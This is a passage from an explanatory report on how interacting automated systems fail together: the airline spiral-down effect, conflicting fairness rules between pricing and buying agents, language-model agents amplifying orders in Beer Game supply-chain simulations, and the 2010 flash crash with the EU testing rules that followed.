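A similar problem can arise inside a single company. In an airline's booking system, one component forecasts demand for expensive tickets, and another uses the forecast to decide how many seats to reserve for them. The number of reserved seats then affects the sales data used for the next forecast. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses how expensive-ticket sales, reserved seats and revenue can decline together when the system makes a wrong assumption about customers.

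The wrong assumption is that demand for expensive tickets does not depend on whether cheap ones are available. Some customers will pay the high fare but take the low one if they can. When the airline offers more cheap seats, these customers buy them, and sales at the high fare fall. The forecasting component then lowers its estimate of demand for expensive tickets. The other component reserves fewer seats for them, so the next flight has even more cheap seats.

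An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), works through a flight with 100 seats, a high fare of 1 and a low fare of 0.7. The airline uses Littlewood's rule, a standard method under which it reserves another seat as long as the chance of selling it at the high fare, multiplied by that fare, exceeds the low fare. With these fares, it should reserve the number of seats that high-fare demand does not exceed on 30% of flights.

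About 50 customers want only cheap tickets, followed by about 50 who are flexible and then about 50 who buy only expensive tickets. The airline models them as about 75 who buy only cheap tickets, followed by about 75 who buy only expensive ones. The best number of seats to reserve is 95, but the airline's model gives 70. If all seats sell, the airline earns about 91 with 70 seats reserved and 98.5 with 95, so the wrong model alone costs it less than a tenth of its revenue.

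The loss grows when the airline updates its forecast from its own sales. With 70 seats reserved, about 100 people are willing to pay the high fare after the cheap seats have gone, but the airline can sell only 70 such tickets, so it records sales of 70. Almost every flight then looks like evidence that demand was no higher than the number of reserved seats. The rule sets that number so that this should happen on only 30% of flights, and the system therefore reserves fewer seats next time. In ten simulated runs of up to 2,000 flights, starting with all 100 seats reserved, the number fell to zero, the worst possible value, where revenue is about 70.

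This could fairly be called a bug because the model of customers is wrong, but that error alone reduces revenue only from 98.5 to 91. The feedback causes the rest of the decline. Each component is also sound by its own standard. The forecasting method is good, and Littlewood's rule is correct if no customers are flexible and the system can observe the full demand. Kleywegt and colleagues wrote that some practitioners already knew of the effect, although their own results come from mathematics and simulation.

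This failure is harder for a manager to notice than the runaway price because it produces no absurd number. The planes are full, and falling high-fare sales seem to confirm the forecasts.

### Two fair rules that block a trade

Agents can also fail together in a single exchange, without a runaway feedback loop. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a pricing agent and a procurement agent, each following a fairness rule set by its company. The pricing agent must leave the buyer a certain share of what the product is worth to the buyer, and the procurement agent must refuse any price that leaves less than a certain share. These rules can conflict because each agent applies its own rule to its own estimate of that worth.

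Suppose both rules set the buyer's share at 20%. The pricing agent estimates that a machine is worth $110,000 to the buyer, so it asks for $88,000. The procurement agent estimates $100,000, so it will pay no more than $80,000. The deal fails, even if the machine cost the seller only $60,000 and a price of $75,000 would have suited both companies. If the estimates were reversed, the asking price would be $80,000 and the procurement agent's limit $88,000, and the sale would go through.

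In general, Xie shows that a deal is possible only if

seller's estimate ÷ buyer's estimate ≤ (1 − share the buyer requires) ÷ (1 − share the seller promises)

With equal shares, the right side is 1, so trade fails whenever the seller's estimate is higher. If each estimate is equally likely to be the higher one, half of the deals fail. A more generous seller leaves some room for the estimates to differ. If the seller promises 30% and the buyer requires 20%, the seller's estimate can be up to 14% higher than the buyer's before the deal fails.

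Testing each agent separately would not reveal the conflict, because each one applies its rule correctly to any estimate the tester supplies. A short joint test would reveal it, as long as the two agents received different information about the same product.

Proving that an agent has followed its rule doesn't necessarily help either. In the example, the buyer could have perfect proof that the seller's agent applied the 20% rule to its estimate of $110,000, and $88,000 would still be over the limit. Evidence for the estimate might help by persuading the procurement agent that the machine is worth more than $100,000. Proof of compliance is useful when the buyer suspects that the seller's agent is charging more than its rule allows.

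Xie extends the model to repeated deals, in which an offer above the buyer's limit can make later sales less likely even if the buyer rejects it. The companies also choose how strict to make their agents. In one example without proof of compliance, the seller lets its agent charge some buyers more, and the buyer demands a 25% share. With proof, the seller restrains its agent, the buyer accepts 5%, and the seller's payoff rises from 0.854 to 1.099, before subtracting the cost of the proof. Xie derived these results from a mathematical model and did not test them on working agents.

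Under other conditions, the companies' best choices form a cycle. Flexible pricing leads the buyer to set a strict limit. That limit makes flexible pricing less profitable, so the seller restrains its agent. The buyer can then relax its limit, which makes flexible pricing attractive again. This feedback comes from people changing the rules they give their agents, and it can occur even if neither agent changes its own behaviour.

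## Language-model agents placing orders in a supply chain

The invented manufacturer and supplier drove each other's behaviour through the price. Orders can also swing out of control when prices stay constant, as companies knew long before they used AI for any purchasing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* describes how executives at Procter & Gamble examined the orders for Pampers. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, and shop sales varied only moderately. Distributors' orders varied more than sales, and Procter & Gamble's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied even more. The company called this the bullwhip effect.

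In 2026, several research groups tested whether language-model agents produce the same effect. All the tests were simulations, so they show what such agents can do to one another but not how often the effect occurs in working supply chains.

### The Beer Game

Most of these tests use some version of the Beer Game, a board game that MIT developed for teaching management students. The four players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy beer from the retailer, which orders from the wholesaler, which orders from the distributor, which orders from the factory. Each week, players fill their customers' orders as far as stock allows, then decide only how many cases to order or, at the factory, to brew.

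An order takes one week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs a firm $0.50 a week, and each case it owes a customer costs $1.00 a week. The players try to keep the chain's total cost low, but they are not allowed to talk to one another, and only the retailer knows what customers buy. Every firm starts with 12 cases. Customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 cases a week for the rest of the game.

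The four firms form feedback loops as well as a chain. A large order can empty the supplier's warehouse, which delays the next deliveries. The buyer's shelves then stay empty, and it may order even more.

### How one extra case becomes sixteen

Suppose customers who have been buying 4 cases a week start buying 5. Each firm aims to hold a fixed amount to cover the delivery time, plus a reserve equal to its customer's latest weekly order. It takes into account everything it already has on order, and all deliveries arrive on time.

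The retailer orders 5 cases to replace what it sold and 1 more to raise its reserve from 4 to 5, for a total of 6. The wholesaler sees its customer's order rise from 4 to 6, so it orders 6 cases plus 2 for its reserve. By the same reasoning, the distributor orders 12 cases and the factory brews 20. A week later the retailer orders 5 again, which leaves the wholesaler with too large a reserve, so it orders only 4. The distributor then orders nothing.

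| | First order after the news arrives | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Retailer | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wholesaler | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Distributor | 12 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Factory | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

The increase doubles at each firm, from 1 case to 2, 4, 8 and 16, so when customers buy a quarter more beer, the factory briefly brews five times as much as before.

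The firms could avoid this by ordering exactly what their customers ordered. But each firm would then ship more than it received until the larger deliveries began, and it would never replace the lost stock. In the standard game, where demand rises from 4 to 8 cases a week, the retailer would lose 4 cases a week for three weeks, which is its whole stock. To rebuild its stock, a firm has to order more than it sells for a while, so some amplification is hard to avoid.

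### Why people over-order

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, working paper 1987, journal article 1989) analysed 11 games played by 44 students and business executives. Factory orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than 8. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings.

That rule also describes how the players themselves ordered:

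order = expected demand + *α* × (target − stock − *β* × goods on order)

Here *α* is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up in one week, and *β* is the share of goods on order that the player takes into account, from 0 (ignoring orders until they arrive) to 1 (counting them fully). The average *β* was 0.34, so a player with 16 cases on the way ordered as if only about 5 were coming. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who keeps ordering more dinners because the first has not arrived. The constructed procurement agent overfilled its warehouse in the same way when deliveries were slow. Most players blamed outside events for the swings their own orders caused.

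Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, argue that the bullwhip effect would occur even if every firm were perfectly rational. They begin with conditions under which the best policy is to order exactly what was sold, and then relax them one at a time. This gives four causes:

- Firms use recent orders to forecast demand, so they treat a jump in orders as a sign of more to come.
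- A supplier that runs short has to ration its goods, so buyers ask for more than they need in order to get a larger share.
- Placing an order has a fixed cost, so firms order rarely and in large batches.
- Prices vary, so firms stock up when goods are cheap, which includes the forward buying in the constructed example.

For the first cause they work out the cheapest policy exactly. If a share *ρ* of any change in demand carries over into the next week, and deliveries take *L* weeks, the retailer should order

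latest demand + *c* × (latest demand − previous demand), where *c* = *ρ*(1 − *ρ*ᴸ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.5 and *L* = 3, *c* is 0.94. The retailer in the table used a value of 1, so its orders would have been almost optimal if demand had behaved this way. The variance of its orders (the average squared distance from their mean) would still have been about 2.8 times that of its sales. The derivation assumes that the firm can return unwanted stock for free, which few firms can do.

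The two explanations lead to different remedies. If people forget what they have ordered, each firm can correct that separately with training or a better program. If reasonable forecasting is enough to cause the swings, the firms need to know more about one another, for example by sharing the retailer's sales figures. Lee and colleagues accept, based on their own experience of the game, that forgetting is part of what happens.

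### Language models in place of the players

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the four players with language-model agents. Each week a program gives each agent its stock, its backlog, the incoming order and its last order and delivery, and the agent replies with the number of cases to order. The researchers tested several models, repeated the game 30 times for each setup, and compared the costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech.

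| Who placed the orders | Cost of a 20-week game |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11,743 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 |
| Student teams, mean | 3,207 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 |
| Student teams, median | 1,735 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 728 |
| Qwen-3 4B with customer demand shared and a budget cap | 652 |

The best setup cost 80% less than the average student team. A few disastrous games pull that average up, however, even though the researchers had already left out one team with a cost of 208,920. Against the median team the saving is 62%, and GPT-5 mini, which beat the average, did worse than the median. Qwen's result is still impressive, since the best of the 11 student teams spent about 696. (The paper's cost table labels this model Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, while the text calls it Qwen-3 4B.)

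Some of this skill may be recall, because the prompt names the Beer Distribution Game and the game's jump in demand from 4 to 8 cases has appeared in published work since the 1980s.

Telling every agent what customers had bought that week cut costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of the variation helped the older GPT-4o mini even more, but newer models did worse with these additions than with the current figure alone. Stating the goal more specifically reduced GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% but raised Qwen's from 728 to 1,236.

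### The same game with different results

Costs varied widely across the 30 games behind each average. In 25-week games, GPT-5 mini's cost averaged 3,927, but its worst game cost 8,644. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, was 45% of the average for GPT-5 mini, 52% for Llama 4 Maverick and 26% for Qwen. Customer purchases and prompts were identical in every game, so the differences began with randomness in the models' answers. With a standard deviation of 52%, an average over three games would typically be off by about 30%, and an average over 30 games by about 9%.

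Long and colleagues call this problem "agent bullwhip". It concerns how much a firm's order in the same week varies from one game to another, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect concerns how much a firm's orders vary from week to week within one game. In week 15 of Qwen's games, the retailer's orders were almost the same in every game, but orders varied more for each firm further up the chain, from wholesaler to distributor to factory. A single firm's orders also varied more between games as the weeks passed. An unusual order in week 6 changes the later stock and deliveries on which the agent bases its next decisions.

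To rule out customer demand as the cause, the researchers ran games in which customers bought 4 cases every week. The orders still diverged, mostly upstream and late in the game.

A common remedy for random errors is to ask the model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. The researchers tried this with 10 and with 100 answers per decision, and the orders varied about as much as before. They conclude that the models lack a sound ordering policy, so asking again only produces the same poor reasoning. This explains why the orders stayed bad but not why they varied, since a bad policy applied consistently would give the same result in every game.

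Their second explanation accounts better for the differences. Voting leaves some randomness in each decision, and the chain amplifies what is left. In a simplified model, each firm aims to have *θ* weeks of forecast demand in stock or on order, and moves its forecast a share *λ* of the way towards the latest order. Each firm then multiplies the variance it receives by at least

1 + 2*θλ* + 2*θ*²*λ*² ÷ (2 − *λ*)

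With *θ* = 4 and *λ* = 0.2, this factor is 3.3 per step, or 36 over the three steps from retailer to factory. Even if voting removed 90% of the variance in the retailer's decisions, the remainder would grow to 3.6 times the original variance by the time it reached the factory.

### What budget caps and further training achieved

Long and colleagues tried a guardrail that stopped each agent from spending more than a fixed budget, so that a firm that ran out of beer could not respond with an enormous order. In the 20-week games, it reduced costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for Qwen. It helped Qwen more in the longer games, where average cost fell by 22%, the cost of the worst game fell by 45%, and the spread fell from 26% to 12% of the average. They set that budget at twice the total customer demand, which a real company would have to guess. A budget that is too low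 would block orders when demand really had risen.

The researchers also trained Qwen further on simulated games with random demand. The training compared games within a batch and made the decisions that led to lower costs more likely. One model learned from all four positions, and four copies of it then ran the chain, each with only its own firm's information. Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, the cost of the worst game from 2,847 to 1,353, and the spread from 26% to 13%. The randomness of language models therefore does not have to produce such large differences in cost.

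When the researchers trained a separate model for each of the four firms on that firm's own costs, the chain's costs were higher than with no training at all. The shared model probably did better because it had learned from every position in the chain. Training on the chain's total cost is unlikely to explain the difference, because the shared model's decisions were also scored on the later costs of the firm that made them. Four independent companies would have to pool their data and run copies of one model to get the same benefit.

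### MANGO Arena

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) simulates a supply chain of a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier, adapted from a classroom game about factory management. Customers want 12 units a period, give or take 3, and an order normally takes three periods to arrive. No company may order more than 60 units at a time or spend money it does not have. Three small models and two scripted policies each played six games of 12 periods, three in normal conditions and three in which a fire stopped the supplier's production for three periods.

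For each company, Amar divided the variance of its orders by the variance of customer demand. The table gives the average over three games.

| Who placed the orders | Retailer, normal | Supplier, normal | Retailer, fire | Supplier, fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through (scripted) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Base-stock (scripted) | 5.8 | 40.9 | 7.1 | 119.8 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7.0 | 52.4 | 8.0 | 110.1 |
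| GPT-6 Luna | 12.7 | 13.1 | 12.1 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5 | 130.4 | 24.7 | 178.9 |

When language models placed the orders, orders varied 7 to 25 times as much as demand at the retailer and 13 to 179 times as much at the supplier. Much of this variation came from batching. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions. A typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. Companies batch orders to save on fixed costs, but this game has no fixed costs.

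Batching greatly increases the ratio when demand is steady. If demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 9 to 15, its variance is 4. An agent that orders 24 units every other period buys the right amount on average, but its orders have a variance of 144, which is 36 times the variance of demand.

Customers still received at least 94% of what they wanted in every game, and the software blocked only 9 of the models' 864 decisions for breaking a rule. But in five of the six combinations of model and condition, the chain as a whole scored lower than it did under the scripted policies.

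Amar then found that many of the upstream figures were unreliable. In the first round, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of Luna's failed for technical reasons, such as a limit on requests per minute. The software treated each failure as an order of zero, which looked like batching. Amar fixed most of these faults and reran both models' games with the same customer demand.

Luna's games with the fire had no failed calls in either round, so only the model's randomness can explain the differences between rounds. In one game the supplier's ratio rose from 8.0 in the first round to 134.2 in the second, almost 17 times as high. In another the factory's rose from 6.9 to 113.4. The retailer's ratio changed much less in the same two games, from 11.0 to 13.6 and from 6.3 to 8.5, so the results would have seemed fairly repeatable if only the retailer had been measured.

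These differences are large enough to change a conclusion. In the first round, the fire seemed to make no difference to the swings in the factory's orders, but in the second it seemed to make them about six times as large. In both rounds, DeepSeek and Luna amplified demand more than pass-through at every company, and DeepSeek also amplified it more than base-stock. Amar did not rerun GLM. The study is a pilot with one prompt, low reasoning effort and only three sets of customer demand, and a variance calculated from 12 orders is imprecise.

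### What comes from the agent and what comes from the chain

The scripted policies help show whether large swings in orders come from a weak agent or an unstable chain. Pass-through orders exactly what the customer ordered, and its ratios stay between 0.7 and 1 in normal conditions, so the delays alone do not enlarge the swings. Base-stock is a textbook policy that keeps a target level of stock, counts the goods on order and adjusts its forecast after each order. It makes no random choices, yet the supplier's orders still vary 41 times as much as demand, so swings of that size can occur without any weakness in a language model. DeepSeek's ratio of 130 is about three times as high, and the excess probably comes from the way it orders, such as batching.

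Base-stock may be an unfairly poor standard in this game, because demand has no trend, so each new forecast only follows chance variation. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, instead used a scripted policy with a fixed target, whose ratios were only 1.06 to 1.19. But a fixed target is safe only if somebody knows that demand will stay the same.

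*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, which may have fewer of these weaknesses. It ran DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in a Beer Game where demand varied randomly between 0 and 8 cases, repeating each setup 32 times. Median order variance was 12 to 23, compared with 6.7 for demand, and orders varied more the further they were from the customer. All the models gave too little weight to goods they had ordered but not yet received. A scripted policy that followed recent demand produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect.

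Joo and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol with the same range of demand and found the opposite. In normal weather, orders varied less than demand at every firm for all four models. Three of the models took into account 47% to 90% of the goods already on order, more than Sterman's players did. The difference may be due to better models. It may also be because these agents were told to minimise the whole chain's cost, while those in the study by Jiang and colleagues minimised their own.

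The result also conflicts less with MANGO Arena than it seems to. An agent that orders 8 cases every other day has a ratio of only 2.4 when demand ranges from 0 to 8, but the same ordering pattern gives 36 in Amar's game. An agent with a low ratio can also order badly. The four chains cost 4% to 77% more than the fixed-target policy, and the worst, Sonnet's, mainly held too much stock.

Some problems arise from the chain itself, and better agents may not remove them. When Jiang and colleagues gave a stronger model to only one firm (the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory), that firm's costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. A firm that compared the models by its own costs would have approved the upgrade. Sharing stock information between the firms removed this conflict.

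Joo and colleagues found a similar conflict with their scripted policy. They simulated a typhoon that might close the port where an importer receives its goods, with several days' warning. The policy orders extra stock equal to the expected shortage. The chain's cost hardly changed when only the importer did this, but it rose by about 10% when all four firms did, because the retailer and wholesaler drew stock away from the importer just before the port might close. Three of the four language models ordered roughly two to four times as much extra stock as the formula gives for the importer alone, and their retailers and wholesalers stocked up too.

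## Trading programs in the crash of 6 May 2010, and the testing rules that followed

Those experiments simulated supply chains in software, but on 6 May 2010 trading programs belonging to many firms reacted to one another's trades in a real market. That afternoon, in what the press called the flash crash, American share prices fell by about 5% in five minutes, with no news to explain it, and regained most of the loss in the next ten. Regulators later obtained detailed trading records.

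Two federal regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. They published their joint findings on 30 September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The report describes a feedback loop between one program that sold according to trading volume and a group of high-speed trading programs.

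### A program that sold 9% of the volume

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. A trader who has sold E-minis gains when share prices fall, so an investor with a large portfolio can sell them as insurance. E-minis trade only on one electronic exchange, which CME Group runs from Chicago.

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that Reuters identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The company said its managers feared Europe's debt crisis would spread to the United States and wanted to reduce the funds' exposure to shares quickly.

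Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' description of the program's rule. It aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time":

contracts to sell each minute = 0.09 × contracts everyone traded in the previous minute

A rule like this normally protects the seller by slowing the sale when few people are trading. Selling all 75,000 contracts at once would push the price down before most of them had found a buyer. Over the previous three days, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, about 2.4 million contracts changed hands in an average 405-minute session, or roughly 5,900 a minute. At that pace the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and finished in 2 hours and 20 minutes. In a component test that replayed those three days, the sale would have looked unremarkable.

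On 6 May the program finished in about 19 minutes. Selling that fast at 9% of market volume requires the market to trade at least seven times as many contracts a minute as it had on the earlier days. Gary Gensler, then chairman of the CFTC, testified that the volume limit might have spread the sale over several hours on another day but may have been ineffective on this one (U.S. Senate, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, 2010).

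### How resold contracts raised the program's sales

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very often and keep only small holdings. Kirilenko and colleagues found 16 such accounts among more than 15,000. They accounted for about a third of trading volume on the three earlier days, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, roughly a twentieth of what the fund wanted to sell. Once they had bought that much, they had to sell, often to another high-frequency trader in the same position.

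According to the staff report, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others in a 14-second period just before 2:45:28, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. Gensler, quoted in Euromoney's *Securities trading*, called this "hot potato volume" because traders were passing positions back and forth within seconds while few people wanted to keep them.

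The selling program counted all these trades as volume. In 14 seconds, the fast traders bought about 200 contracts net from the rest of the market, but their trading raised the program's sales for the next minute by as many as 2,430 contracts (nine per cent of 27,000). CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010) likewise reports that the program sent more sell orders as trading volume rose. Those orders gave the fast traders more contracts to pass on.

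A simple model gives the loop gain. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *m* times within a minute, counting the program's own sale. Selling one extra contract then adds *m* to the volume, which raises the program's sales a minute later by 0.09*m*, so the gain is 0.09*m*. If every contract goes straight to a buyer who keeps it, *m* is 1 and the gain is 0.09. The gain exceeds 1 only if each contract changes hands more than 11 times.

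The loop can do damage well before that point. If the rest of the market trades *V* contracts a minute, the program's sales settle at 0.09*V* ÷ (1 − 0.09*m*). That is about 10% of *V* when *m* is 1, 16% when *m* is 5 and 90% when *m* is 10. The published accounts do not give *m*, so it is uncertain whether this loop would have run away by itself. In his lecture slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, Kyle claims only that the burst of volume sped up the sale and probably increased its temporary effect on the price.

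### Safety limits that removed the buyers

A larger sale need not cause a crash if enough people are waiting to buy. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser on how the investigators had worked, describes how the waiting buyers disappeared. On the morning of 6 May, the exchange held orders to buy about 100,000 E-minis. By mid-afternoon, after a day of bad news from Europe, the total was below 50,000. It was 15,000 at 2:40 and only about 1,000 roughly five minutes later.

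The SEC interviewed trading firms for two and a half months to find out why. The firms said that they had cut back or stopped because prices were moving too fast and they had reached their limits on positions, risk, losses or system load. SEC staff had expected to hear about technical faults at the exchanges. The firms could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Trading on wrong prices was unsafe, and many firms did not want to trade at those prices even if they were right.

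Each firm's limit made sense for that firm. But when one firm stopped buying, the next sale moved the price further, which could push other firms past their own limits. A limit that protects one firm can therefore strengthen the feedback loop for everyone else.

The fall then spread from futures to shares. Arbitrage programs, which trade on differences between prices that should match, bought the cheap E-minis and sold the shares in the index. Berman describes how Procter & Gamble shares went from being down 23% on the day to being down 36% a minute later, because nobody would put up about $25 million to buy them at the 23% discount. They rose by more than 25% in the following five minutes.

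Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes, and somebody paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). Some sell orders were matched with stub quotes, which are placeholder offers to buy at a penny or so. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

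### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 a safeguard called stop logic halted E-mini trading for five seconds. CME had built it for stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. One stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next, so a series of them forms a small runaway loop. If the exchange's software finds that such a series would move the price by more than 6 index points, about half a per cent at the time, it stops all trades. During the pause traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, and an auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

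The price stopped falling after the pause and was back at its pre-crash level by 2:55. During the five-second pause, firms could not add to the volume by reselling, the price could not fall further and push firms past their limits, and anyone who thought the price was too low had time to enter an order. The pause covered only E-minis, and many individual shares kept falling after 2:45, including those that traded at a penny.

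The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in about six minutes afterwards, more than twice as fast. The price rose throughout those six minutes. The same rule did no visible harm once enough buyers had returned.

It is less certain that the pause itself brought traders back. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these trades as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could now tell old prices from current ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the labels to catch up. Berman offers some evidence against the explanation. He reports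 that most of the firms the SEC interviewed used direct feeds from the exchanges and did not consider the delayed public feed much of a problem.

### What each program was built to do

| Program | What its owner built it to do | What it did on 6 May |
|---|---|---|
| The fund's selling program | Sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of recent volume | Sold them all, in about 19 minutes |
| High-frequency traders' programs | Trade often and hold little | Never held more than about 4,000 contracts |
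| Arbitrage programs | Buy the cheaper of two matching products and sell the other | Bought E-minis and sold shares, which spread the fall |
| Trading firms' safety limits | Stop trading in extreme conditions | Stopped trading, which removed buyers |
| CME's stop logic | Pause trading before a price moves too far | Paused trading for five seconds |

All of these programs did what their owners had built them to do, except, arguably, the fund's. It kept to its 9% target, but the target was meant to avoid disturbing the market. The rule used volume to estimate the number of willing buyers, and volume became a poor estimate once traders began passing contracts among themselves. Berman points out that the program had no throttle based on price or time. If it had stopped whenever the price fell 2% in five minutes, for example, the fund would have left the feedback loop early, with less of its hedge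 in place.

Kirilenko and colleagues provide the best evidence on the high-frequency traders. They measured, second by second, how the traders' holdings changed as the price changed on 3, 4 and 5 May, then tested whether this relationship changed during the crash. They found no significant change while prices were falling, so a test that replayed an ordinary day would have shown much the same behaviour that these programs displayed on 6 May. The slower intermediaries, classified in the study as market makers, did behave differently during the crash.

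High-frequency traders could still do harm without changing their trading pattern. They bought in the first minutes, which slowed the fall, and then quickly sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as the price dropped further. Kyle concludes in his slides that their holdings were too small to have caused or prevented the crash.

### Disputes over the cause

CME Group (2010) objected to the focus on the fund as soon as the report came out. The fund's sale made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 5% of sales during the three and a half minutes of steepest decline. The program sold more than half its contracts while the price was rising. Its orders were also small, so other traders could not tell how much the fund planned to sell.

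These figures are compatible with the loop. The program sold 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of the current minute's volume fell below 9% whenever trading sped up. If volume grew by 80% from one minute to the next, the program's share would be 5%. In such a loop, other traders should also account for most of the selling by the end. But the program's share would also have been small if its sale had hardly mattered, so these figures are not enough to settle the question.

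Berman replied to such criticism two weeks later. The investigators already knew that the fund's individual trades did not match every move in the price. They claimed that the order changed how other traders behaved, and that this effect took several minutes to spread. Their evidence was a second-by-second CFTC analysis of trading, an early version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues. That study and the staff report are therefore less independent of each other than they may seem. Several of the study's authors had also worked for the CFTC.

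Eric Hunsader of the data company Nanex told Euromoney that the fund was a red herring. He blamed a single trader who bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and sold them all within 50 milliseconds, breaking through ten levels of buyers' prices. He said the sudden repricing of shares and funds then produced more data than many systems could process. If he is right about the trade, it was an extreme case of the reselling the regulators described, but he attributes the damage to the overloaded systems.

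In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen give suggestive evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrage programs normally connect E-mini sellers like the fund to the much larger pool of people willing to buy American shares. Without them, the fund depended on the buyers on one exchange, which made the sale very expensive. This would explain why the price fell so far, but it does not rule out a loop in the E-mini market.

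Five years after the crash, police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from Britain. American prosecutors accused him of contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means creating a false impression of supply or demand with orders the trader intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, according to Dechert (2020), the law firm that represented him. In January 2020, a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the light sentence to his "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats.

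If Sarao caused the crash, it was closer to an attack than to an interaction failure. His guilty plea establishes that he placed deceptive orders, but not how they affected the market. Aldrich and colleagues examined the complete E-mini order book, including orders that never led to a trade. They found a large surplus of sell orders in the hour before the crash, as the prosecutors said, but it was far from the current price. On the days they studied, surpluses that far away had little or no connection with later price changes. They conclude that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash, and that the staff report's explanation fits the data. They cannot rule out that some programs were monitoring for exactly this signal and drove ordinary investors away.

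In a simulation by the same researchers, a large sell order can produce a crash without any news. The risk depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up other people's orders to slower investors who trade on what shares are worth. The simulation makes the feedback loop plausible, but it does not show that the loop caused the 2010 crash. Nobody can rerun the day, and researchers do not have the specifications of the programs that were trading.

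### What EU rules require firms and exchanges to test

Most trading firms would have had the same difficulty before the crash, because they could test their own programs but not the other programs these would interact with in the market. The European Union has since set detailed testing requirements in two regulations that supplement MiFID II, its main law on financial markets.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, applies to investment firms that use trading algorithms. Before deploying or substantially updating an algorithm, a firm must have a clear method for developing and testing it. The firm must also run conformance tests, which check that its systems process market data correctly and communicate properly with the exchange's systems. These resemble the integration tests that check whether an order arrives in the right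 format.

Once a year, the firm has to test whether its systems and controls can withstand increased order flows or market stresses. It may use its own test environment or one that an exchange or vendor provides, but it remains responsible for the testing.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), or RTS 7, applies to exchanges and other trading venues. A venue must require its members to certify that they have tested their algorithms to avoid creating or contributing to disorderly trading. It must also give them a test environment, which can be a simulator that imitates the real market as closely as possible, including disorderly conditions, or a set of dummy securities that exist only for tests.

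None of these duties requires a firm to test its algorithm against other firms' programs that react to it. The certificate comes close to requiring this, because an algorithm can contribute to disorder only through its effect on others. But according to the recitals to RTS 7, which explain the purpose of its articles, such tests are meant to show how an algorithm responds to circumstances that could make trading disorderly. A firm can satisfy that by observing what its algorithm does during a replay of the recorded prices of a crash, which stay the same whatever the algorithm sells.

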